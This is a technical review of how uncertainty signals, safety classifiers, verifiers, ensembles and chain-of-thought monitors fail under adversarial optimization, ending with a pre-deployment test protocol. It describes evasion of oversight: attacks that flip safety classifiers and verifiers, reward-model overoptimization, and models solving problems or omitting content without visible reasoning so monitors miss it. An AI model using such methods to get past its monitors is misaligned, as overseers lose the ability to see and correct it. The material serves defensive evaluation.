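The developers in these studies wanted the detector to work, but an operator may want a gate to fail for certain people. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to avoid a group of applicants. Refusing them openly could attract a regulator's attention. If the model is "uncertain" about them, the lender can put them through a slow, demanding review until many give up.

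To show that this is possible, Rabanser and colleagues retrained calibrated models to be unsure about a chosen group while still predicting the right label. The table gives the results on four datasets. The last column is the gap between confidence and accuracy in the band of confidence scores where the group ended up.

| Task | Target group | Share of data | Accuracy before → after | Calibration error before → after | Gap in the affected band |
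|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores seeking home-improvement loans | 2.2% | 91.7% → 91.8% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Income | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0% → 84.9% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 56.9% → 57.0% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Type of object | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0% → 83.9% | 0.066 → 0.182 | 0.58 |

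Accuracy within the target groups also stayed the same, so an accuracy audit would have found nothing. A ranking test would have shown only a small drop in AUROC. In the loan example, the group contains about 2% of all correct answers, so moving all of them from the top of the confidence ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by only about 0.02.

Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit to detect unexplained doubt. The auditor collects reference cases with known answers, runs the model on them and checks calibration separately in each band of confidence scores. If a model reports a confidence of 0.6 in its predictions for 100 applicants but is right about 94 of them, it is far more accurate than its confidence implies. The auditor flags any band where the gap between accuracy and confidence exceeds a tolerance set in advance.

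Checking each band separately matters because the average calibration error over all cases can hide miscalibration in a small group. The average did rise in all four examples, but in the willow example it rose by 0.116, and a group with 1% of the cases can change it by at most 0.02. The retraining must therefore have also disturbed the model's confidence in other images, which made the manipulation easier to notice than it had to be.

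Rabanser and colleagues treat a large gap as a reason to investigate, not as proof of bad intent, since ordinary models are often poorly calibrated. A small gap is reassuring only if the reference cases include enough of the affected people. Detection became less reliable as the researchers removed members of the target group from the reference data. They also prove that an operator can construct a network that changes the scores inside a chosen region and leaves every other output the same. No number of test cases outside that region could reveal the change.

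The audit also has to prevent the operator from lying about the results. A company may refuse to reveal its model's weights, but an auditor who simply accepts its confidence scores can't tell whether they are real. A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem with a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company first commits to a model, so it can't later substitute another without detection. It then proves that this model produced the confidence scores on the reference cases and that the gap in every band is within the tolerance.

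The proof makes the calculation trustworthy but doesn't ensure that the reference data are representative. It also requires a lot of time and communication for large models. For the loan model, it takes 0.42 seconds per case, or about seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For the network that estimates age from photographs, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per case, so 1,000 cases would take almost four days.

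### Visible reasoning

A signal can also become less useful when nobody trains against it. Many developers monitor language models by reading the reasoning the models write before acting or answering. This monitoring works best when a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem and has little control over what the text reveals. General improvements in a model can weaken both conditions.

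*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any reasoning. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models can do when instructed, and the study gives no figure for how often they do it in ordinary use.

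OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could solve more problems without written reasoning, and that some changes in network design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI considers both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but concludes that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies a faulty reward as another cause of reduced monitorability, and warns that the reasoning may also change simply because the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer that earns the reward.

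General training doesn't weaken every signal. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests, trained on the base models of four model families. The probes ranked requests about as well on two later versions of each model, one trained to reason and one trained to chat, even though the direction that represents harmfulness had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

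## Do separate checkers, ensembles or robust training keep a signal reliable?

Separate checkers, ensembles and robust training each help against some attackers, but none of them protects a signal against all attackers. A separate checker helps mainly while the attacker can't access it, and an ensemble cancels only the errors its members don't share. Training a whole detector on attacked inputs has given the strongest results, but those results are for detecting unfamiliar images rather than wrong answers.

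### A separate verifier

Nearly every signal inside the answering model collapsed when an attacker altered the image. An alternative is to ask a different model. Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave the image, question and answer to a second, independently trained model, which judged whether the answer was correct. They tested 12 pairs of answering model and verifier, giving the attacker progressively more access to the verifier. The attack still had to leave the answer unchanged.

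| Attacker's access to the verifier | Method | Mean AUROC of the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 0.655 |
| None | Reuse images optimized against the answering model | 0.571 |
| Decisions | Search using only the verifier's verdicts | 0.601 |
| Scores | Search using the verifier's exact scores | 0.480 |
| White-box | Follow the verifier's gradient | 0.287 |

The figures for attackers with no access and attackers who saw only decisions are too close to rank, because searching with decisions alone did not reliably beat reusing old images. The clear losses came when the attacker could see scores or gradients. One of the 12 white-box results was statistically weak, and without it the white-box mean is 0.246.

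The verifier did better than the answering model's own signal, which fell to about 0.05 on the same reused images, but 0.571 is not much better than chance. The verifier was also weaker than the typical internal signal to begin with. An operator who switches to a verifier of this kind therefore has to run a second model, loses some performance on ordinary inputs, and is protected only while the attacker can't query the verifier's scores or obtain its weights.

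Even when the attacker could query the verifier, the verdict flipped on only about half of the items. An attacker who sees only verdicts gets no hint about which changes to an image help until one of them flips the verdict. In the strongest pair, items that never flipped started at an average distance of 0.335 from the verifier's decision boundary, compared with 0.047 for those that did. The first flip in that pair took a median of 132 queries, against 52 to 63 for weaker verifiers. The budget of 8/255 limited how far a score could move, so the attack could not push the verifier's most confident judgements across the boundary.

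An operator can therefore partly predict whether a verifier will survive an attack by measuring its distance from its decision boundary beforehand. A large distance helps only where the verifier is right, because a confident mistake is just as hard to change.

### A second classifier as an alarm

A second model can also help detect attacks on the first. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared the scores of two safety classifiers, which estimate how likely a prompt is to be harmful. A difference above a threshold raises an alarm, and Leong set the threshold so that 5% of clean inputs would exceed it.

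The attack searched for 20 tokens to add to each of 100 prompts so that the first classifier, a DeBERTa model, would score the prompt as safe. Of these prompts, 49 ended with a safe score. Llama Guard, the second classifier, flagged 37 of the 49 (75.5%), and another model, Text-Moderation, flagged 46 (93.9%). At least one of the two flagged 48. With random tokens in place of the optimized ones, Llama Guard flagged only 6 of 49, so its flags were not just a reaction to gibberish. But raising an alarm when either checker disagrees with the first classifier can increase false alarms. If each checker has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate can be as high as 10%, and Leong did not adjust the thresholds to compensate.

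Leong found no clear benefit from choosing a second classifier with a different design. Text-Moderation, the best single checker, belongs to the same family as the classifier under attack. The comparison included only four models, so this is weak evidence against mixing designs, but it suggests that the important factor here was whether the attacker had optimized against the checker.

The alarm was much less useful when the attacker had access to both models. In a test on two versions of a larger DeBERTa model, 11 of 20 prompts ended with safe scores from both versions. Some of those prompts already had a safe score from one of the models before the attack. Of the 13 prompts that both models first scored as harmful, 6 ended with safe scores from both. Leong's search used only an approximate gradient for the second model, so a better attack might succeed more often.

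Another version of the attack tried to keep the disagreement small by minimizing

a + 2(b − a)²

where a is the first classifier's harm score and b is the second's. If b stays at 1, this expression is smallest at a = 0.75, so the attack stalls while the first classifier still rates the prompt as harmful. It failed on 14 of 20 prompts with one pair of models, and 9 of those 14 stalled very near 0.75. With another pair, it failed on only 3 of 10. An attacker who noticed the stall could simply choose a different objective.

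A checker can also fail without an attacker if its token limit is too low. Reasoning models write hidden reasoning before they answer. With a limit of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid safety scores in 100 attempts each. Software that converts an empty response into a default score would hide this failure. To score half of the prompts, o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens when they were benign and about 117 when they were harmful and had attack tokens added, although the harmful prompts were also longer.

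### Ensembles

Developers can combine several checkers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using the set-up of Gao and colleagues, where a larger reward model provides the reference score. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

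A quarter of the training labels were reversed to imitate disagreement between human raters. In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500, the ensembles finished with reference scores about 75% higher than the average single reward model. Using the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimization, but using the minimum score or penalizing variance between the scores did not. Under PPO, those two methods needed a small KL penalty to keep reference scores from declining. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced its performance. Training five small reward models takes fairly little compute because they all start from the same pretrained model.

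These rules work when at least one judge resists the error. Here three invented judges score three answers.

| Answer | True quality | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Fools one judge | 3 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Fools all three | 3 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.9 |

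Used alone, judge 1 would pick the answer that fools only judge 1. All three rules reject that answer but pick the one that fools every judge. The judges disagree about this answer no more than they do about the sound one.

### How much averaging can remove

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose there are k judges, each with error variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the summed errors consists of k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average error:

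σ² (1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k)

The first part shrinks as k grows, and the second approaches ρσ². With σ² = 1, the results are as follows.

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.920 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.525 | 0.905 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.505 | 0.901 |

When the correlation between judges is ρ = 0.5, averaging even 100 of them doesn't halve the variance of a single judge. The effective number of judges, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance as k correlated ones. For five judges at ρ = 0.5 it is 1.67, and adding more never brings it above 2.

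In an audit of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent judges. This estimate may be too low, because they measured each judge's error against another learned judge. Noise in that reference shifts all the apparent errors together, so it can't be distinguished from an error the judges share. If four judges had independent errors of variance 1 and the reference's error also had variance 1, the judges' apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.5, and the panel would seem to be worth only 1.6 judges instead of four.

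Disagreement between judges can't show whether they share an error. Its expected size is σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k, so judges whose errors are nearly identical disagree least, and averaging their scores helps least. Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error can never be detected from the scores alone. In the table of invented judges, the three scores for the last answer would be unchanged if its true quality were 7 and the judges shared no error. Only outside evidence about quality, such as an exact check of the answer, can distinguish these cases.

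An ensemble can still allow more optimization before the damage becomes serious. If the average error has variance v and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and any constant offset is set aside, the expected overstatement of the best-of-N winner is at most

√(2v log N)

For one judge with error variance v = 1, the upper bound on the selected candidate's expected error is 3.7 at N = 1,000 candidates. Averaging five such judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 lowers v to 0.6, so the bound doesn't reach 3.7 until N = 100,000. This bound doesn't apply to heavy-tailed errors.

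Afrin and Shihab found modest gains from combining judges in a test on real models. Five judges selected among up to 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The full panel chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overstated scores less. No other method of combining scores picked clearly better answers than the plain mean. This seems to conflict with the results of Coste and colleagues. But 32 candidates may be too few to expose the mean's weakness, and only 3% of the answers were correct, so the test had little power to distinguish between the methods.

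Training the judges from different random seeds may not make their errors different enough. Afrin and Shihab report that, in earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues, differences introduced before reward-model training helped more than those introduced during it, and all members of the ensemble still missed some of the same flaws.

### Training a probe to resist

Robust training is meant to fix the signal itself. In adversarial training, developers attack the inputs during training and teach the system to give the right output anyway. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained probes with a reward for keeping their scores steady under the attack. They used four reward strengths on each of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

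The probes became more robust only by becoming less informative. For Gemma 3 on POPE, the probe with the weakest reward had a benign AUROC of 0.865 and an attacked AUROC of 0.061. Increasing the reward raised the attacked AUROC to at most 0.385, still below chance, and by then the benign AUROC had fallen to 0.629. Before the experiment, the researchers defined success as an attacked AUROC above 0.55 and a benign AUROC above what the answer's wording alone could achieve. No probe met both criteria, and the closest, for LLaVA-OneVision on POPE, had a benign AUROC of 0.755 and an attacked AUROC of 0.536.

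An invented example shows how such a trade-off can arise. Suppose a probe reads two independent features of the internal state, each with a standard deviation of 1. Right and wrong answers differ by 2 on average on the first feature, but the attacker can move that feature by 1.5 on any item. They differ by only 0.5 on average on the second, which the attacker can't move.

| Features in the probe | Benign AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
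|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.921 | 0.240 |
| Both, equally weighted | 0.894 | 0.401 |
| Second only | 0.638 | 0.638 |

Training can change the probe's weights, but it can't make the first feature harder to move. The most robust probe therefore ignores that feature and relies only on the second, which carries little information.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained only the probes and left the vision-language models frozen. They did not test whether training the models themselves could make their informative features more stable.

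### Training the whole detector

Azizmalayeri and colleagues did use robust features, though for a different task, recognizing unfamiliar images. Their detector starts from an ordinary image classifier that had already been adversarially trained. A second network, the discriminator, uses the classifier's features to classify each image as familiar or unfamiliar. A third network generates features of unfamiliar images, which gives the discriminator more varied examples than a fixed collection could.

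During training, the researchers attacked both the familiar images and a set of real unfamiliar ones (photographs of food), and trained the discriminator to classify the attacked images correctly. The table gives AUROCs at an attack budget of 8/255, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. Each of the last two rows is for a detector with one part changed.

| Detector | No attack | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
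|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Mahalanobis distance, Vision Transformer | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Robustly trained detector | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |
| Same, with ordinary features | 0.706 | 0.263 | 0.147 | 0.029 |
| Same, with ordinary training of the discriminator | 0.947 | 0.741 | 0.720 | 0.511 |

The robust detector's AUROC is 0.052 lower than the plain distance's on unaltered images, but its gain under attack is much larger. The task is harder with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, and the detector's AUROC there was 0.877 without an attack and 0.553 when both kinds of image were altered.

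The robust features contributed more than the robust training of the discriminator did. Like a probe, the discriminator uses features that stay fixed during its training. The probes of Khanmohammadi and colleagues may therefore have failed because ordinary training had produced features that are easy to move, rather than because the features were frozen. This is only a suggestion, because a feature that shows whether a photograph is of a familiar kind may be much easier to protect than one that shows whether an answer is right.

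### What a certificate adds

An attacked AUROC reflects only the attacks tried, and a stronger attack may lower it further. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) reports an attacked AUROC of 0.745 for ACET, a method that trains a classifier on altered unfamiliar images, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) reports 0.040 on the same datasets for a retrained ACET that was attacked in more ways. The retrained version also used a different network and different training images, so the stronger attack may not explain the whole difference.

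A certificate replaces the search for a bad case with a calculated limit. Bitterwolf and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each part of a network could take. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b + 1 from two pixels with values a = 0.50 and b = 0.40. Its output is 0.80. If the attacker can change each pixel by 0.01, the highest possible output uses the largest a and the smallest b:

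2 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.39 + 1 = 0.85

The same reasoning gives a lowest value of 0.75. These two limits become the input range for the next layer, and repeating the calculation through the remaining layers gives an upper limit on the network's confidence. The method assumes that all units in a layer can reach their extremes at the same time, which is usually impossible, so the limits become looser in deeper networks.

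The guaranteed AUROC is the share of pairs in which the familiar image scores higher than the unfamiliar image possibly could after any allowed alteration. The true worst case lies between the guaranteed AUROC and the AUROC measured under attack.

To get useful guarantees, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks to keep the upper limit low on a chosen share of the unfamiliar training images. These results use CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set and a budget of 0.01 of the brightness range, or about 2.5/255.

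| Share of images with a penalized limit | Benign AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.929 | 0.225 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 0.903 | 0.324 | 0.118 |
| 80% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| 100% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

A stronger guarantee again lowers performance on unaltered images. This is probably partly because the unfamiliar training images included some of CIFAR-10's own categories, so the network could not lower its confidence on those without also lowering it on familiar images. When the familiar images were photographs of house numbers, which look very different from the unfamiliar ones, the guaranteed AUROC was at least 0.973 on all four test sets, at three times the budget.

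Meinke and colleagues removed most of the cost by dividing the work between two networks. A small certified network estimates the probability s that an image is familiar, and an ordinary classifier chooses among K categories. The combined probability of a category is

s × (classifier's probability) + (1 − s)/K

The classifier's probability is at most 1, so the combined confidence is at most s + (1 − s)/K. With ten categories and a certificate that s is at most 0.2, the combined confidence is at most 0.28, even if the attacker completely controls the classifier's output.

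In one comparison, two detectors trained on photographs of animals both had an AUROC of 0.969 at recognizing flowers as unfamiliar, and their classification accuracies were 97.10% and 97.25%. Under attack, the detector with ordinary training on unfamiliar images had an AUROC of 0.002. The certified detector had an AUROC of 0.580, and no attack within the budget could have lowered it below 0.575. The guarantee therefore came with almost no loss of performance on benign data here.

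### What a certified AUROC leaves open

A guaranteed AUROC of 0.575 is weak, and on some of the other test sets the guaranteed value was below 0.5. AUROC also averages over pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images, so it doesn't measure how well a gate works at its one threshold. Meinke and colleagues report that no existing method, including theirs, gives a useful limit on how many altered unfamiliar images would pass a gate that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

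The certificate covers only alterations to unfamiliar images within the stated budget, so an attacker could still alter familiar images to set off false alarms. It also doesn't cover whether the classifier's answers are right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues point out that existing certificates don't guarantee that right and wrong answers remain separable when the prediction stays the same, a guarantee that a gate on a model's answers would need.

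Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, extended certificates to any network by smoothing it. Smoothing averages the network's confidence over many noisy copies of the input, 10,000 in their experiments. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged confidence can't change by more than

√(2/π) × (length of the alteration) / σ

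Length here means the Euclidean distance between the two images. The certificate applies only to the smoothed network. It holds only with high probability because the average is an estimate.

The limit can be very loose. With σ = 0.12, changing every colour value in a CIFAR image by one brightness step produces an alteration of length 0.217. The limit then allows the confidence to change by up to 1.4, more than its whole range. Franco and colleagues report a guaranteed AUROC of 0.890 for their detector on CIFAR-10, but this figure differs in meaning from the earlier ones because it has no fixed budget and its calculation assigns zero to any image the method can't certify, which is the best possible score for an unfamiliar image.

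Their detector also removes noise from each image before classifying it. Adding this step to Meinke and colleagues' detector raised the attacked AUROC from 0.642 to 0.832, while the guaranteed AUROC for pixel changes of up to 0.01 stayed at about 0.60. Franco and colleagues note that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks much less effective. Some of the gain may therefore come from a weaker attack, not a stronger detector. Similarly, when Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried smoothing on a few of their own combinations, it seemed to withstand reused images but failed against an attack designed for it.

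Certificates can also demand a great deal of data or computation. Afrin and Shihab derived one for the errors of an ensemble under best-of-N selection. With 80 pairs of answers it was valid but told them nothing, and they estimate that a useful version would need about 100,000 pairs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces a computationally demanding certificate with a less demanding approximation and limits how often the approximation wrongly approves an input. This limit holds on average over all inputs, not for each kind of input. Even with a 5% limit, every wrong approval could fall within one small group of inputs, and an attacker who found that group could keep choosing inputs from it.

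## Which tests would reveal the difference before deployment?

A developer can reveal the difference by fixing each gate's threshold, attacking the gate at several budgets, and comparing the results with those obtained without a gate. The nine steps below combine checks that researchers have mostly used separately.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) illustrates several of these tests. It evaluates gates for an AI agent that schedules maintenance for simulated aircraft engines. A model reads a window of recent sensor data and predicts how many more cycles the engine will last. If the gate accepts the prediction, the agent acts on it. Otherwise, the case goes to a person. An attacker slightly alters the sensor data so that a healthy engine seems to need immediate maintenance. Each gate was tuned to refer at most about 5% of clean windows to a person.

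| Gate's signal | Clean windows referred | False alarms, fixed attack | False alarms, attack adapted to the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the prediction's uncertainty range | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance from ordinary sensor data | 1.9% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Consistency with the engine's recent history | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The fixed attack alters every window in the same way and is not adapted to the gate. An engineer who saw only the results on clean data and under this attack would choose the Mahalanobis distance, but an attacker who knows its threshold gets past it half the time. The history check is harder to evade because remaining life never increases, and never drops by more than one cycle per cycle of operation. A prediction that breaks this pattern by too much goes to a person.

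### 1. State who optimizes, with what access and budget

A signal can withstand one optimizer and fail against another, so the test needs a written description of the optimizer it covers. The description should state whether the optimizer changes inputs, selects outputs or trains the model, what information it can use, and how many attempts it gets. Information alone can affect the result substantially. The separate verifiers that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested did much worse against attackers who could see scores or gradients than against attackers who saw only verdicts.

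The number of attempts can also matter. In the maintenance system, false alarms with the history check are 4.6% when an attacker alters a single window. An attacker who alters every window can shift the prediction gradually, because each accepted prediction joins the history that the gate uses to judge the next one. False alarms then reach 63.8%, which is an upper bound because Arunkumar and colleagues assume that the attacker can place the prediction anywhere within the budget's range.

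The optimizer may also be the company that runs the system, a possibility that *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) discusses. In that case, someone outside the company has to control the test.

### 2. Fix the thresholds and the pass mark first

Developers set a deployed gate's threshold before an attack, so a test that sets it after seeing the attacked scores measures a gate that nobody could have deployed. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors, which look for prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It sets the detectors' thresholds to flag 5% or 1% of benign prompts, then checks whether those rates hold on benign traffic that resembles real use.

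The referral rate can drift from its target even when the data stay the same. When Arunkumar and colleagues tuned the history check on individual windows with a target of 5%, a version that stored five predictions referred 14.0% of clean test windows. A referred prediction doesn't enter the history, so the gate compares the next windows with outdated information and may refer them too. Tuning on whole engine histories reduced the rate to 3.4%. This method needs at least 19 engine histories for a target of 5%, and 99 for a target of 1%.

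The developer should also write down the pass mark, for example that at most 8% of accepted answers may be wrong at a budget of 4/255. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for a related decision, whether to replace a confidence score with a repaired version. The rule works like a series of bets. The stake starts at 1, grows on each held-out question where the repaired score has a smaller squared error than the old one, and shrinks where the error is larger. If the repaired score is no better on average, the expected stake never exceeds 1, so the chance of ending with 20 or more is at most one in 20. The developer adopts the repaired score only if the stake reaches 20.

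The guarantee no longer holds if the developer chooses the rule or the number of questions after looking at the results. The rule counts questions rather than answers because ten answers to the same question may share a mistake. Dey and colleagues found that a lower squared error doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions about which answers to review. The pass mark for a gate should therefore be based on which answers it accepts and which it refers for review.

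### 3. Keep the answers and labels fixed

A change in confidence may be appropriate if the answer changes too. Testers should therefore discard any alteration that changes the answer, as Khanmohammadi and colleagues did, and keep the original score for any item the attack could not alter.

A text monitor's score should also fall if someone rewrites a harmful request until it is harmless, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) checks that each rewritten case still contains the harm. Its adversarial test has only 40 cases of each kind, which is too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. A monitor that caught all 40 could still plausibly miss 7% of such cases.

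Tests that involve selection or training change the answers by design, so testers should keep the standard of correctness fixed by using the same answer key or reference judge throughout.

### 4. Plot AUROC and selective risk against the budget

The test should cover at least four or five optimization budgets, including zero, because tied signals may differ clearly only at moderate budgets. It should use the same items for both signals. Testers should report coverage along with AUROC and selective risk, because a gate can keep its selective risk low by accepting almost nothing.

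The attack is worth continuing past the expected budget until at least one signal fails. If neither fails, the attack may be too weak to show a difference between them.

Small differences between the curves may be noise. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) ran the same small model twice on the same 96 arithmetic questions. Semantic entropy, which is high when a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, had AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867, so they treat differences below about 0.04 as noise. *SIEVES* (2026) warns that on a small dataset, coverage at a low level of risk can depend on a few answers. If a gate accepts 200 answers and two are wrong, a third wrong answer among the 200 would raise the selective risk from 1.0% to 1.5%.

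### 5. Attack the gate itself, with several optimizers and restarts

An attack can fail because the signal is strong or because the search was poor. The attack also has to target the gate, as the two results for the Mahalanobis distance in the maintenance system show. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found more generally that a monitor's measured miss rate depends on how testers generate and optimize the attacks.

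Testers should run several kinds of search and keep the most damaging result for each item. The searches should target both the signal and closely related quantities, such as the output probability, because an indirect attack sometimes does more damage. Repeating each search also helps, since many searches begin at a random point. If one run has a 20% chance of succeeding on an item, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

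Restarts also use queries. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that restarts and extra tuning unfairly favor attacks that use more resources, and compares attacks within a fixed query budget. Two signals likewise need to be attacked with the same total number of queries, including restarts, or the one attacked with more queries will look weaker.

An attacker with a larger budget can do everything that an attacker with a smaller one can, so a signal's attacked AUROC should not rise as the budget grows. If the curve rises by more than noise would explain, the search at the larger budget has missed a stronger attack.

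### 6. Test false acceptance and forced abstention separately

Attackers may want the gate to accept wrong answers or to stop accepting right ones. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) classes attacks that gain access to what a classifier protects as integrity violations, and attacks that deny access to legitimate users as availability violations. Abstention makes the second goal easier to reach. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes attackers who deliberately trigger it. The damage then depends on what the system does next, since a weak backup model will make more mistakes and human reviewers may be overwhelmed.

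Arunkumar and colleagues altered the sensor data to push the history check's score above its threshold, and the gate referred 96.1% of cases. At their assumed cost of $45 per referral, this comes to about $43 per decision. The agent made no errors but did almost no useful work. The attack is easy to notice because it raises the referral rate far above the rate on clean data. The researchers suggest monitoring that rate and limiting referrals for each engine, but they tested neither.

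Forced abstention is sometimes harmless. *A Research Agenda* (2019) gives the example of a spam filter that abstains on an attacker's messages. If the filter treats those messages as spam, the attacker gains nothing. Abstention becomes harmful when the filter also abstains on innocent messages.

A signal may be much easier to move in one direction than in the other. In the maintenance system, the attack could lower the predicted life of a typical window by 67.0 cycles but raise it by only 8.8. Testers should therefore draw two curves, one for the share of wrong answers accepted when the attack raises the signal and one for the share of all cases referred when the attack lowers it. They can then compare the referrals with the number of cases reviewers can handle.

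### 7. Check the highest scores in a pool as large as N

If the system will choose the best of N answers, testers need to examine the answers it would choose. Overall scores are very inefficient for this. Signals E and F, which differed only in the top 0.1% of answers, had AUROCs 0.002 apart. Reducing the standard error to half that difference would take about 144,000 labelled answers.

Labeling only the answers with the highest confidence scores takes far fewer labels than labeling a random sample. A random sample of 3,000 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one from the top 0.1%, but one answer is too few to estimate an error rate. If testers label 29 independent answers from the top 0.1% and all are correct, they can rule out an error rate of 10% or more in that group with 95% confidence, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. They need to score about 29,000 answers to find those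 29, but don't have to label the rest. Ruling out an error rate of 1% or more takes 299 labeled answers, all correct, and about 299,000 scored answers.

In a simple version of this audit for best-of-1,000 sampling, testers draw 1,000 candidates for each of 29 questions and check every winner. If errors are concentrated in one kind of question, such as coding, they need 29 questions of that kind.

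A larger pool gives a steadier estimate for each question. Gui and colleagues compute the exact average over all possible draws of N candidates from a pool of M. The highest-scoring candidate is selected in a fraction N/M of those draws. At N = 1,000, it therefore accounts for the whole estimate if the pool has 1,000 candidates, but only a quarter of it if the pool has 4,000.

### 8. If the signal will enter training, run a short trial

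Tests on a fixed model can't show how the model will change when training rewards a high confidence score. The developer should run a short trial of that training and save the model at regular intervals. A reference score that isn't used in training then shows whether the answers are improving. For each saved model, testers should also measure the signal's AUROC on that model's answers and read some of them.

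A second trial, identical except that the signal only monitors the model, helps separate the effect of training on the signal from other changes. *More Is Never Less* (2026) makes a similar comparison for malware detectors that learn from new files every month. It tests them without an attacker, then with attacks that never enter the training data, then with attacked files included in the next round of training. A detector could do well in the first two settings and still learn something harmful from the attacked files.

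The trial also has to be long enough to catch a late decline. In the medical-rubric training of Yang, Guo and colleagues, a decline began around step 240, so a trial that stopped at step 200 would have missed it. The developer should therefore keep measuring the reference score during the full run and decide beforehand how large a drop will end the run.

### 9. Compare the gate with having none

*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) shows that, in theory, a decision-maker who abstains optimally does at least as well as one who can't abstain, even when people adapt their behaviour to the rule. A real gate that accepts only high-confidence answers may be far from optimal. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports that, with no attacker involved, DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, was right on 85.3% of all questions but on only 55.1% of the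 30% where it was most confident, and 11.3% of the top 10%. Accepting every answer would have been much more accurate than accepting only the most confident ones.

Adding a check can also make an attack more successful. In the maintenance system, one check compares the agent's decision with the one a simple rule derives from the predicted remaining life. The sensor attack succeeded 88% of the time against an agent with only this check, compared with 54% against an agent with only a defensive prompt. In 102 of 300 attacked cases, the agent had cautiously requested an inspection. The check rejected this request because the rule, using the corrupted prediction, required immediate maintenance, and the agent chose that when it tried again.

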